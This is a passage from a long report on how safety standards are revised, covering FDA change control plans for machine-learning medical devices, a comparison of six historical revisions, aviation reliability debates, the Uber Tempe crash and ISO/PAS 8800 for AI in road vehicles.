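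This works well enough for an infusion pump, which may go years without a major redesign. Machine-learning software is different because developers train it on many examples instead of writing out the rules it uses to read an image. They can often improve it by retraining it on more examples. Retraining can affect the result for any patient, so it will often need a new review. If a company retrains its model every three months and each review takes six months, hospitals will always be at least two versions behind.

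In an April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA defined a *locked* model as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. The machine-learning devices it had authorised by then were typically locked. A maker can retrain a model in steps, keeping it locked between updates and testing each new version before release.

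A *continuously learning* model updates itself while in use. If it learns from radiologists' corrections, it may get better at reading images from a hospital's new scanner, but it may also pick up that hospital's mistakes. Copies in two hospitals could soon give different answers for the same patient, and neither would be the version the regulator examined. Requiring a fixed design only delays updates to a model retrained in steps, but a model that never stops learning has no finished design to approve.

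### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA proposed letting a maker include a *predetermined change control plan* in its first application. The plan would describe the changes the maker expected and how it would control them, and the FDA would review the plan along with the device. The agency had already tried this with several gene-sequencing tests, but warned that it might need new legal authority to apply the idea fully.

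Congress provided that authority in December 2022 for medical devices generally, not just those with AI. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* sets two limits. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get a weak device approved by promising to improve it. And only the version that the FDA reviewed can serve as a predicate, which prevents a competitor from claiming equivalence to a version the agency never examined.

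The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. The current version, issued under the same title in August 2025, recommends the same three parts for a plan.

The final policy is narrower than the 2019 proposal, which would have let some plans extend a device to new groups of patients, or change its role from spotting early signs of a disease to helping make a definitive diagnosis. Under the 2022 law, planned changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA also generally excludes changes to which conditions or patients the device is for, because it finds most such changes hard to assess in advance.

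### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The right-hand column below shows what a plan for such a device might contain.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Possible content for the X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often updates will come, whether they are automatic, and whether every site gets the same one | Retrain once a year to reduce false alarms; engineers release the same version to every hospital |
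| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each version | Test on X-rays kept apart from the training data; release only if the results meet set limits |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Fewer false alarms, but a risk of missing more misplaced tubes in some groups of patients |

Suppose the original program catches 90% of misplaced tubes and wrongly flags 10% of correctly placed ones. The plan allows a new version only if it raises significantly fewer false alarms and is no more than 5 percentage points worse at catching misplaced tubes. Test results vary by chance, so the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of misplaced tubes caught must lie above −5 points.

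The maker runs both versions on 2,000 X-rays with correctly placed tubes, and false alarms fall from 200 to 140. It also runs them on 400 X-rays with misplaced tubes. The new version catches 12 that the original missed but misses 16 that the original caught:

difference = (12 − 16) / 400 = −1 point

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(12 + 16) / 400 ≈ 2.6 points

The interval runs from −3.6 to +1.6 points, so the new version passes, although it may be slightly worse at catching misplaced tubes. With only 100 X-rays and the same proportions, the interval would run from −6.2 to +4.2 points, and the version would fail.

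If the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each lose 2 points and pass, and the program would end up catching 80% of misplaced tubes instead of 90%. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the one before it. The second of those updates would already fail the comparison with the original.

If a version fails because of the planned change itself, the maker must record the failure and not release that version. A change outside the plan usually needs a new submission, even if it works well. In the FDA's example, the maker has to apply again after using the same X-rays to train the program to detect collapsed lungs, even though the program does so just as accurately. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the device or go to court.

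### A real update

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve made under such a plan. The program reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024. The second version adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the program uses the original model when any of these is missing.

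The team tested both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. The original identified 34 of the 83 and the new version 37. Among the other 217, the original correctly ruled out the disease in 188 and the new version in 191. These gains are small enough to be luck, but the plan required only that the new version be no more than 10 points worse, so it passed easily.

A 10-point margin is generous for a program that finds 41% of cases, since a loss that large would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to identify, though the plan also required sensitivity above 30%. A more serious weakness is that the test reused the 300 patients from the study that had supported the original authorisation. This allows a clean comparison but gives no evidence about new patients, and a maker that tried enough versions on the same scans would eventually find one that looked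 better by chance. Some of the authors work for the company that makes Fibresolve.

### What the FDA now approves

For updates made in steps, the plan mainly makes approval happen earlier. The FDA must still be satisfied about every planned change, but it decides before the maker builds the new version. The maker must still produce the same evidence it would otherwise have submitted, and keep it on file.

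One substantive change is who judges that evidence. The FDA approves the test and the pass mark, and the maker then decides whether the new version has passed. The FDA reviewer therefore has to spot a badly chosen pass mark or test set without seeing the results.

The fixed design has in effect become a fixed range of designs. Continuous learning would require a larger change, and the FDA has approached it cautiously. The agency will consider plans with automatic updates, but suggests that makers set boundaries on them and discuss them with the agency first. In all six of the guidance's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer tests the change before releasing it.

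### Why few devices have plans

The FDA has authorised many AI devices, but few with change plans. According to IntuitionLabs, a Congressional Research Service brief from June 2026 put the number of AI-enabled devices at about 1,450. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had change plans. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology.

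The final guidance came out only in December 2024, which may partly explain that year's low figure. But a later study, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), also found low use. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that most makers were not using plans and that the researchers called this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices.

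The rules suggest some reasons. A maker submitting a plan has to know what it will want to change, and must also design the tests. If the FDA finds problems with the plan that the maker can't resolve, the agency may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. A company in a hurry to start selling may prefer to leave the plan out, though adding one after the device is on sale takes another submission. Officials recalled in an FDA webinar that commenters had asked during consultation for plans to cover more types of change. That would make plans more useful, but the agency would have to judge more changes that are hard to assess in advance.

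### When the patients change and the software does not

A locked model can also get worse. A hospital may buy new scanners or start treating sicker patients, so that its images no longer resemble those the model learned from. Engineers call this *drift*. It undermines the fixed-design premise more than retraining does, because performance can change even when the software doesn't.

A change plan can help by making drift a trigger for retraining, but someone has to notice the drift first. Suppose a hospital has 60 misplaced feeding tubes a year and the program's detection rate falls from 90% to 80%, so that expected misses rise from 6 to 12. The hospital investigates only if it counts 11 or more misses in a year, which would happen by chance in about 3% of years with no drift. It then has about a one in three chance of not noticing the problem that year. Even this requires someone to check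 every X-ray the program did not flag, because otherwise the hospital could not count all the misses.

The FDA expects makers to monitor their devices after updates, and asks whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. In 2025 it went further with draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which discusses monitoring plans to detect drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. Hospitals can also do some of the monitoring. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, recommends checks for British hospitals and has an appendix on the effects of software and scanner updates.

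Critics reply that outsiders can't tell how well the monitoring works. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* quotes researchers who accept that the FDA receives reports from manufacturers but object that clinicians cannot read them. The FDA does recommend that manufacturers publish a summary of each plan and tell users what an update changed, but this information doesn't show a radiologist whether patients are better off.

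### Europe and the international position

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar rule. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification" and so do not require a new assessment. But under EU medical device law, when an independent assessment body has approved a device's design, the maker needs that body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. An exemption under the AI Act does not by itself remove that requirement.

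Britain's medicines and devices regulator has been testing change plans through a trial programme called AI Airlock. The *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* notes that data and the setting in which a model is used shape its outputs in ways that can be hard to anticipate. This is a problem for any plan that has to assess an update's effects in advance. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the EU, Britain and the United States, has now agreed on principles for regulators that want to adopt such plans, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

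### Why this moved faster than IEC 62304

The FDA went from discussion paper to final guidance in less than six years, while the second edition of IEC 62304 has taken more than a decade and is still a draft. The most important difference is probably who could block the change. The FDA had to consider comments, but it did not need two-thirds of national standards bodies to agree, and Congress settled whether it had the legal authority.

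The FDA also asked less of companies. A change plan is optional, and a maker can instead keep applying for each significant change. The new edition of IEC 62304 would change the rules for the standard's existing users and extend them to new users. The comparison somewhat favors the FDA, because its guidance is not binding and covers only one country. Low use of the plans also shows that companies can be slow to adopt an optional revision, even one that was published quickly.

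### Generative models

Generative models, which produce text or images, are harder to fit into this system. Under the 2019 definition, a locked model gives the same result for the same input. A generative model's output is often partly random, so the same input can give different results even though nobody has changed the model. Its answers are also open-ended, which makes it harder to set a pass mark like the one for misplaced tubes.

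The FDA (2026) asked for views on generative AI medical devices in an August discussion paper that covers risk, review before sale and monitoring afterwards. Under the paper's approach, the agency would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much a wrong output matters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but wants it refined (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American officials have also discussed frameworks better suited to these products.

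Some makers will build their devices on a general-purpose model from an outside supplier. If the supplier updates the model, the device may change without its maker having planned, retrained or tested anything. A change plan can require the maker to test each new version before switching to it, but this works only if the supplier keeps the old version available until testing is finished.

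## What has predicted a successful revision

Compulsory proof and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) were both ambitious methods with powerful critics. The UK Ministry of Defence dropped its requirement for proof after 14 years, whereas the NRC now uses PRA in licensing reactors. The table compares these two revisions with four others on the three tests of success.

| Revision | Kind | Time taken | Adopted? | Changed decisions? | Reduced harm? |
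|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic failure (IEC 61508) | Added beside random hardware failure | 13 to 15 years, from task group (1985) to publication (1998–2000) | Yes, across many industries | Probably, but most design records are private | Unknown; HSE never repeated its incident count |
| Safety integrity levels (IEC 61508) | Added development methods to a numerical target, under one name | The same 13 to 15 years | Yes | Yes, on how rigorously developers work | Unknown; nobody has tied the levels to software failure rates |
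| Compulsory proof (00-55) | Replaced testing as the main evidence | 2 years from draft to interim standard; withdrawn 14 years later | Briefly | Yes, on at least one project, SHOLIS | Unknown |
| PRA (NRC) | Added beside design basis accidents | 23 years, from the start of WASH-1400 (1972) to the policy on using PRA (1995) | Yes, after a partial rejection in 1979 | Yes, on changes to plants | Plausible, but accidents are too rare to measure it |
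| 100% assumption (IEC 62304) | Replaced an estimate with a fixed value | Published in 2006, narrowed in 2015, still under revision | Yes, then narrowed | Probably, by favouring protection outside the program | Unknown |
| Change plans (FDA) | Added beside the normal application | Under 6 years (2019–2024) | By the FDA and Congress, but by few makers | For a few devices | Too early to tell |

No measurements are available for the last column, so the cases can only show what helps a revision get adopted and stay in use. Four of the six revisions are still in force, although few manufacturers use change plans. The ministry withdrew its requirement for proof, and the IEC narrowed the 100% assumption after nine years. Six conditions might explain the difference.

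### Accidents and authorities

An accident that the new concept had already explained predicts a successful revision better than a disaster alone does, because most disasters change no core concept. PRA is a good example. Three Mile Island combined a small leak with operator error, the danger that WASH-1400 had singled out, and the accident revived interest in PRA only ten weeks after the NRC's commissioners had disowned the study's overall estimate. The concept of systematic failure had weaker support of this kind. No single famous accident led to IEC 61508, but HSE had dozens of incidents on file that worn-out hardware could not explain.

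Fukushima is the clearest counterexample. NRC staff had already pointed out that there was no safety goal for land contamination. The accident exposed that gap, yet the Commission left the goals unchanged.

Another claim is that a revision needs an authority that can compel its use. Britain's offshore safety cases support this, since regulations made them compulsory only two years after Lord Cullen recommended them. Sometimes the regulator itself has to be pushed. According to Wellock, a federal court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1971 to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental statements, and the new Environmental Protection Agency pressed it to justify leaving out the worst reactor accidents. The AEC had already promised a senator a new accident study, but its overworked staff made no progress on it until this pressure grew.

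The Ministry of Defence could refuse to buy software, and it used that power to demand proof. The requirement still failed, partly because the ministry also wanted commercial software whose makers would not release the code. By contrast, IEC 61508 spread widely even though no EU directive gave it legal backing.

### Adding to the old concept

All four revisions that lasted left the old concept in place, while the other two replaced something. A revision that keeps the old concept threatens fewer people. Hardware engineers kept their failure calculations when IEC 61508 added systematic failure, and reactor designers kept their design basis accidents when the NRC took up PRA.

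Proof offers the best test of this claim, because standards bodies have tried both requiring it and making it optional. Six years after the ministry stopped requiring proof, RTCA published DO-178C, the current standard for aircraft software. *What is DO-178C?*, by the programming-tool maker AdaCore, explains that the revision changed the core text only modestly but came with supplements on particular methods, including formal methods. Aircraft makers could now use proof in place of some tests, but did not have to. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that this substitution was cost-effective for two companies. Their team included engineers from Airbus and Dassault-Aviation.

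The comparison is imperfect because proof tools had improved by then, and companies that volunteer for a method tend to be the ones it suits. But letting companies choose methods that suit them is also an advantage of making a method optional, since nobody has to prove properties of code they cannot see.

A replacement can also be adopted, as the 100% assumption was. It stopped makers from estimating how often their software failed, yet the EU harmonised the standard and the FDA recognised it. The assumption displaced little, because there was no agreed way to make the estimate. Adding an option is weaker because makers who see no benefit can carry on as before, as the low use of change plans shows.

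### What an assessor can check

Someone who signs a certificate needs something to check. Safety integrity levels (SILs) provide this, because the standard lists methods for each level and the developer's records show which ones the team used. The safety case gave assessors less to check, and the Ministry of Defence later brought back established standards for clarity.

Fenton and Neil compared the 1991 version of 00-55 with the British safety standard for pushchairs. Of the 115 requirements in 00-55, 88 concerned the development process, 13 concerned people and tools, and 14 concerned internal features of the software and its documents. None stated how the finished software had to perform in use. All 28 requirements in the pushchair standard concerned the pushchair itself, including 11 about how it performed. An assessor could check all 28 objectively.

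Being easy to check does not make a requirement useful. A draft of IEC 61508 required source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable", which an assessor could judge only by taste. Fenton and Neil showed several ways to make the first of these checkable:

- The developer supplies a report that justifies the code's readability.
- The code has at least one commented line for every four without comments, and no module is longer than 1,000 lines.
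- An independent reviewer with a computer science degree and five years of technical editing spends at least three hours on each module and scores it 3 or more out of 4.

An assessor could verify any of these without judging the code, but there is no clear evidence that any of them prevents accidents. The developer could meet the first with a badly argued report.

Checkable requirements do not always succeed. The ministry dropped its requirement for proof, even though few kinds of evidence are easier to check than a proof that a computer has verified.

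### Readiness and trial documents

The failure of 00-55 also suggests that methods, data and trained people should be ready before a standards body makes a method compulsory. One specialist company did the proofs for SHOLIS, the warning system for helicopter landings, in the mid-1990s. But other suppliers called the requirement unrealistic, and probably few of them had comparable tools and staff.

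PRA started before it was ready. There was little operating data, the AEC adviser who recruited the study's director doubted that anyone knew how to do it, and a later review found serious faults in the result. But the project helped build the expertise it lacked. It employed nearly 60 experts, and Wellock records that the agency later built a group around some of them to find uses for PRA in regulation. The NRC's policy on using the method came 20 years after the study's final report. The older rules still applied during that time, so plants did not depend on an immature method alone.

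A trial document should reveal such problems early. Fenton and Neil judged the 1996 draft of IEC 61508 much better than an earlier one because assessors could check more of it objectively. The NRC tried out its safety goals for two years before adopting a final version.

The ministry also issued 00-55 as an interim standard first, but it later dropped the requirement despite the good results from SHOLIS. The second edition of IEC 62304 has been through several drafts without being published. A trial can show whether a method is practical and whether the wording is clear, but people may still object to the change for other reasons.

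### Whether safety standards work

These conditions concern whether people accept and use a revision. Whether the revision makes anyone safer depends partly on whether safety standards work at all, and researchers have rarely tested that.

Fenton and Neil came across more than 250 software standards and found no evidence that any was effective by their criteria. They were more troubled that the standards were written in such a way that "we could never determine whether they were effective or not". They proposed splitting each standard into small parts, each with one stated benefit. Researchers could then check whether projects that followed a part more closely got more of its benefit, and at what cost.

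In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway describe a workshop they organised at NASA's initiative in 2014 to plan such tests. They found little compelling evidence about the overall effect of software safety standards, and no agreement on what it would mean for one to "work". A standard might limit uncertainty about how a system will behave, prevent particular mistakes that caused earlier accidents, teach developers good habits, keep incompetent developers out of the market, or give assessors the leverage to demand a safer design. The last two effects could occur even if the standard's technical requirements did little, as long as it was hard to meet and somebody enforced it. Several participants thought the best teams would go on building safe software if the standards disappeared.

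Graydon and Holloway also explain why an industry's good safety record does not prove that its standards work. Developers who follow a standard closely may build safe systems because they are careful, not because of the standard. Different projects also use different versions of a standard, and some assessors are reportedly lenient. Experiments could separate these causes, but students are poor stand-ins for professional engineers, and professionals have little time to volunteer. Companies hold much of the historical data and worry that sharing it could help competitors or lead to lawsuits. One suggestion was for a trusted broker to collect the data, remove the companies' names and pass it to researchers.

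Little evidence has been published, and it is hard to interpret. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) cites an analysis of software for a military transport aircraft that found no significant difference in the rate of code anomalies between Level A, the strictest level, and Level B. This is weak evidence against the standard, because Level A adds only one objective to the 65 for Level B, and a code anomaly need not cause a failure. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (Prokop) sorts 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 to find where automation is most likely to fail. A list of failures can guide designers, but calculating a failure rate for software built to any standard also requires the hours of successful operation.

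Daniels proposed a direct experiment in which one team would check existing open-source software to Level D. A second team would check the same software to Level C, then do the extra work for Levels B and A in turn. Counting the defects found at each step would show what each level added for the effort. This would measure how well the checks find defects, but not how often the remaining defects would cause a dangerous failure.

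Without such results, even a sensible-looking revision can weaken a standard. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the example of a Level A rule that requires engineers to derive tests from the requirements and to exercise the code's branches thoroughly with those tests. Beyond its obvious purpose of thorough testing, the rule forces engineers to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. A cheaper method that tested just as thoroughly might lose those benefits without anyone noticing.

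### Experience or calculation

Aviation is the usual evidence that standards and safety calculations work. John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, thinks people misunderstand why flying is safe. Downer's *Rational Accidents* argues that near-perfect reliability should be impossible, because even the most rigorous tests and models can contain hidden errors. Downer's earlier article, *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), explains how airliners achieve it anyway.

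No test can confirm a target of one failure in a billion hours, so engineers test the parts and combine the results, usually by assuming that duplicate parts fail independently. Downer adds that each test differs from real flight in ways that may matter. For example, to check that an engine can survive a bird strike, testers fire freshly killed birds into it, because thawed birds have lost moisture. Experts still argue about which birds to use, how many and at what speed. These doubts hardly matter for a target of one failure in a thousand hours, but when the target is one in a billion, a small misjudgement about the real world can make the calculation worthless.

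Most airliners have nevertheless been about as reliable as the calculations predicted. Downer thinks this is because regulators rely mainly on the record of earlier aircraft. Makers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them for a great many hours, and investigators study each failure closely. After the loss of two Comet airliners in 1953 and 1954, investigators found cracks at the corners of the rectangular windows that pressure tests had not revealed. Later airliners have had rounded windows. Military aircraft used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before airliners did. A regulator can therefore expect a new model to be about as reliable as the last one.

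Concorde is Downer's main test case because it broke with the usual design. It crashed once in about 50,000 flights. With only one crash, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. Downer cites an estimate that someone taking a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash, or about one death per 10 million flights. Even the lowest plausible rate for Concorde is five times worse. But the contrast looks stronger than it is, because Concorde became a good example only after it crashed. Until July 2000 it had never crashed, though it had made too few flights to rule out a crash rate of one in 20,000.

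In Downer's view, reactors have little of aviation's advantage. There are only about 400 of them, their designs vary, and lessons from one may not apply to another. Downer concludes that their calculated risks deserve much less trust than those for aircraft. This is a stronger reason to doubt a PRA's total risk estimate than its ranking of causes.

Other researchers partly support the claim about stable designs. *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)* (Spinardi and Slayton, 2015) says that long-range airliners have changed only incrementally in fifty years. But *Radical innovation in scaling up* (Slayton and Spinardi, 2016), a study of Boeing's Dreamliner, found, by Downer's account, that many engineers saw the aircraft's composite structure as a radical change. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the industry is. Downer may be right, but the argument can't be tested if every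 innovation that works is afterwards counted as a small one.

Rushby gives more credit to the standard. He writes that DO-178B seems to be effective, probably because its requirements are sound and people apply them diligently, and perhaps also because of the industry's safety culture and caution. He also notes that lessons from accident investigations go into later standards. On this view, experience and standards can both explain the success, because a standard is one of the main places where an industry records what it has learned. Rushby thinks the approach may suit medical devices less well, because they vary much more than airliners do.

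New technology has also made flying safer. According to Rushby, crashes in which disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into the ground once caused half of all aviation deaths, and a software-dependent warning system has largely eliminated such crashes. Downer could answer that this system warns the pilots but does not change the basic aircraft.

The Boeing 737 MAX fits this argument less easily. It was a new version of a design that had flown for decades, yet two of the planes crashed within five months of each other. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treats the crashes as avoidable and as a sign that Boeing's culture had declined. He also admits that regulators can never perfectly define a "light modification". Keeping a design stable therefore protects passengers only if someone notices when a change is too large to count as light.

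If Downer is even partly right, a revised aviation standard could look successful almost regardless of its content, as long as designs changed slowly and investigators kept learning. We therefore can't tell from the safety record which of the six conditions reduce accidents.

### How much six cases can show

The pattern for adding and replacing fits all six cases, but chance could produce such a fit. Suppose that none of the six conditions mattered and that each held in four of the six cases. There are 15 ways to choose four cases from six, so each condition would have a 1 in 15 chance of holding in exactly the four revisions that lasted. If the conditions were independent, the chance of at least one such match would be 1 − (14/15)⁶, or about 34%. There are also effectively only about five cases, because systematic failure and SILs come from the same standard.

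The FDA's change plans were optional, were authorized by law and went through a public draft, so their quick approval can't be credited to any one of these. The sample also leans towards well-known revisions that historians write about, such as PRA, because ideas that committees drop early may leave no public record. If committees often drop proposals to add a concept, adding one is less reliable than it looks here.

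Once a revision's outcome is known, it is easy to find a condition that seems to have predicted it. The ministry dropped compulsory proof, so SHOLIS now looks like the work of an unusually capable company. If the requirement had lasted, the same project would look like evidence that industry was ready. Wellock warns that PRA's eventual success has given its histories "a narrative of inevitability".

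Several of the conditions help adoption by reducing what people have to give up or by making compliance easy to show, but neither effect makes a system safer. They can even do harm, as when the convenience of SILs makes it easier for buyers to mistake them for failure rates. An accident that matches the new concept is a better sign that a revision will improve safety, because it shows that the danger is real. Methods that engineers have already tried are also a better sign, because the engineers have had a chance to see them fail.

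| Condition | Does it predict adoption? | Does it predict less harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to the old concept | Moderate evidence, helped by the two attempts at proof | Unclear: old protections stay, but a hazard can fall between the two concepts |
| Methods, data and people are ready | Moderate for compulsory rules, weak for gradual ones | Plausibly |
| An assessor can check it | Moderate, but not enough by itself | Only if the thing checked affects safety |
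| An authority can compel use | Moderate for speed, weak for whether the revision lasts | Only if the required method works |
| An accident already explained by the concept | Weak: one clear success and one clear failure | Plausibly, for accidents of that kind |
| A trial document comes first | Weak | Only if the body acts on the results |

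## Hazard without malfunction: driver assistance, machine learning and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, is an adaptation of IEC 61508. ISO published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018. Its premise is that hazards come from malfunctions, such as a chip burning out or a programming error making the steering pull to one side. Engineers rate each possible malfunction by how badly it could hurt someone, how often drivers are in situations where it could do so, and how easily they could keep control. The rating determines how rigorously the developers must work.

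This premise suits an airbag controller, which is nearly always safe if it works as designed, but it is much less suited to a system that has to interpret the road. Emergency braking may stop a car on a clear motorway because a steel bridge reflects radar much as a stationary lorry does. The driver behind may then hit the car, even though nothing in it has broken and the program runs as its developers wrote it.

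### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

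| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
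| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip. It first detected the woman from about 107 metres away. Under the limits Uber had set for automatic braking, the car needed roughly 41 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in about 2.1 seconds at 44 mph.

The car did not brake in time because of how Uber had designed its software. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept losing the data showing that she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. When it finally detected an emergency, it held off braking for one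 second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. By then the car could not avoid her. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften a crash, and it hit her at 39 mph.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its system's "functional limitations". Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests without fully replacing it.

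The existing concepts arguably covered part of this crash, since IEC 61508 counts an error in the specification as a systematic failure. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had met people crossing mid-block, so someone could have specified that the software should expect them. Uber also changed the software after the crash to keep an object's history. The misclassification is harder to count as a specification error. Nobody could have written a rule that identifies every person pushing a bicycle at night, so there was no correct specification for the software to violate.

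### Functional insufficiency

To complement ISO 26262, ISO published ISO 21448, first as a publicly available specification (PAS) in 2019 and then as a full standard in 2022. According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with the performance limits of sensors and AI components and with misuse by drivers. The PAS covered only driver assistance, where a human must keep watching the road, but the full standard also covers cars that drive themselves.

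Its central concept is *functional insufficiency*, a weakness in a system's specification or performance that can cause a hazard even when nothing has malfunctioned. In Tempe, discarding the object's history was a weakness in the specification, and the unstable classification was a weakness in performance. Such a weakness causes harm only when a particular situation exposes it, which in Tempe was a person walking a bicycle across a road at night.

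ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A person uses a crosswalk in daylight, and the car stops | A person crosses mid-block, which the developers know the car handles badly |
| **Unknown** | A parade float blocks the road; nobody has tested this, but the car would stop | A person pushes a bicycle, and nobody has noticed that the classification keeps changing |

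Developers can reduce known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They have to search for unknown hazards through test driving, simulation and analysis.

The search gets slower as it goes on. If there are 10,000 different hazardous situations and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles, it will meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. After 100 million miles of testing, the team will have met about 63% of them. If it fixes every one, the car will still meet one of the remaining 37% about once in 27,000 miles, so the testing will have made it less than three times safer.

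Developers therefore keep finding such situations after cars are in service. According to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* page, 13 driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo reportedly drove into closed freeway construction zones in April and May 2026 after failing to recognise the closures.

### What machine learning adds

Under ISO 26262, developers write a requirement, trace it to the code that carries it out, review that code and check that their tests exercise it. This does not work for a neural network, the kind of model in most pedestrian detectors. A network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network gives the right answer for most of a large set of labelled images. The code only multiplies and adds, so a reviewer could check every line without learning whether the network recognises someone in a raincoat. One test image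 also runs nearly all of the code, which brings the usual measure of test coverage close to 100%.

The training images take the place of a specification. If hardly any of them show people pushing bicycles, the developers have left those people out without deciding to. Correcting a mistake is also less predictable than in ordinary software, because retraining changes weights throughout the network. Improving a detector's recognition of people with bicycles may make it worse at recognizing people with prams.

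The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely deals with AI. Its software part lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among the design techniques, makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. The entry covers programs that diagnose and correct faults, not AI in general, and a developer may still use such a technique after justifying it to the assessor. The third edition adds a clarification on AI, but most of the detail is in separate documents.

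One of these is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which classifies AI in two ways. *Usage levels* describe how close the AI is to the safety function, from making the decision itself to having no influence on it. *Technology classes* describe how well existing methods apply:

- **Class I:** existing safety standards are enough, as they might be for a small decision tree that an engineer can read from top to bottom.
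- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra methods that make up the difference.
- **Class III:** nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods.

Most of the practical difficulty is in deciding whether a given neural network belongs in Class II or Class III. The joint ISO and IEC group planned the report's successor, TS 22440, as a technical specification so that it could set requirements, and divided it into requirements, guidance and examples.

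### Inside ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds and focuses on machine learning. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance but does not interpret the road.

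In the introduction, ISO explains that AI has so many uses and is changing so fast that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for achieving an acceptably low risk. Developers must instead build an *assurance argument*, in effect a safety case for the AI parts of the car.

The work follows an AI safety lifecycle. Engineers first analyse hazards for the whole vehicle under the older standards and assign some of the resulting safety requirements to the AI system. The AI team makes these requirements more precise, chooses a design, and prepares data. It trains and tests the model, analyses what went wrong, then repeats the earlier steps as needed. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what goes into the requirements, including a definition of the inputs the system must handle and any insufficiencies that engineers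 discover once cars are on the road.

### A requirement for a pedestrian detector

Suppose the vehicle-level analysis allows emergency braking to miss one in 100,000 of the pedestrians in its path. The camera takes ten images a second, and the car can still stop if the detector finds the pedestrian in any of the first five. If p is the chance of missing a pedestrian in one image, and the images are independent, the requirement is:

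p⁵ ≤ 1/100,000, so p ≤ 0.1

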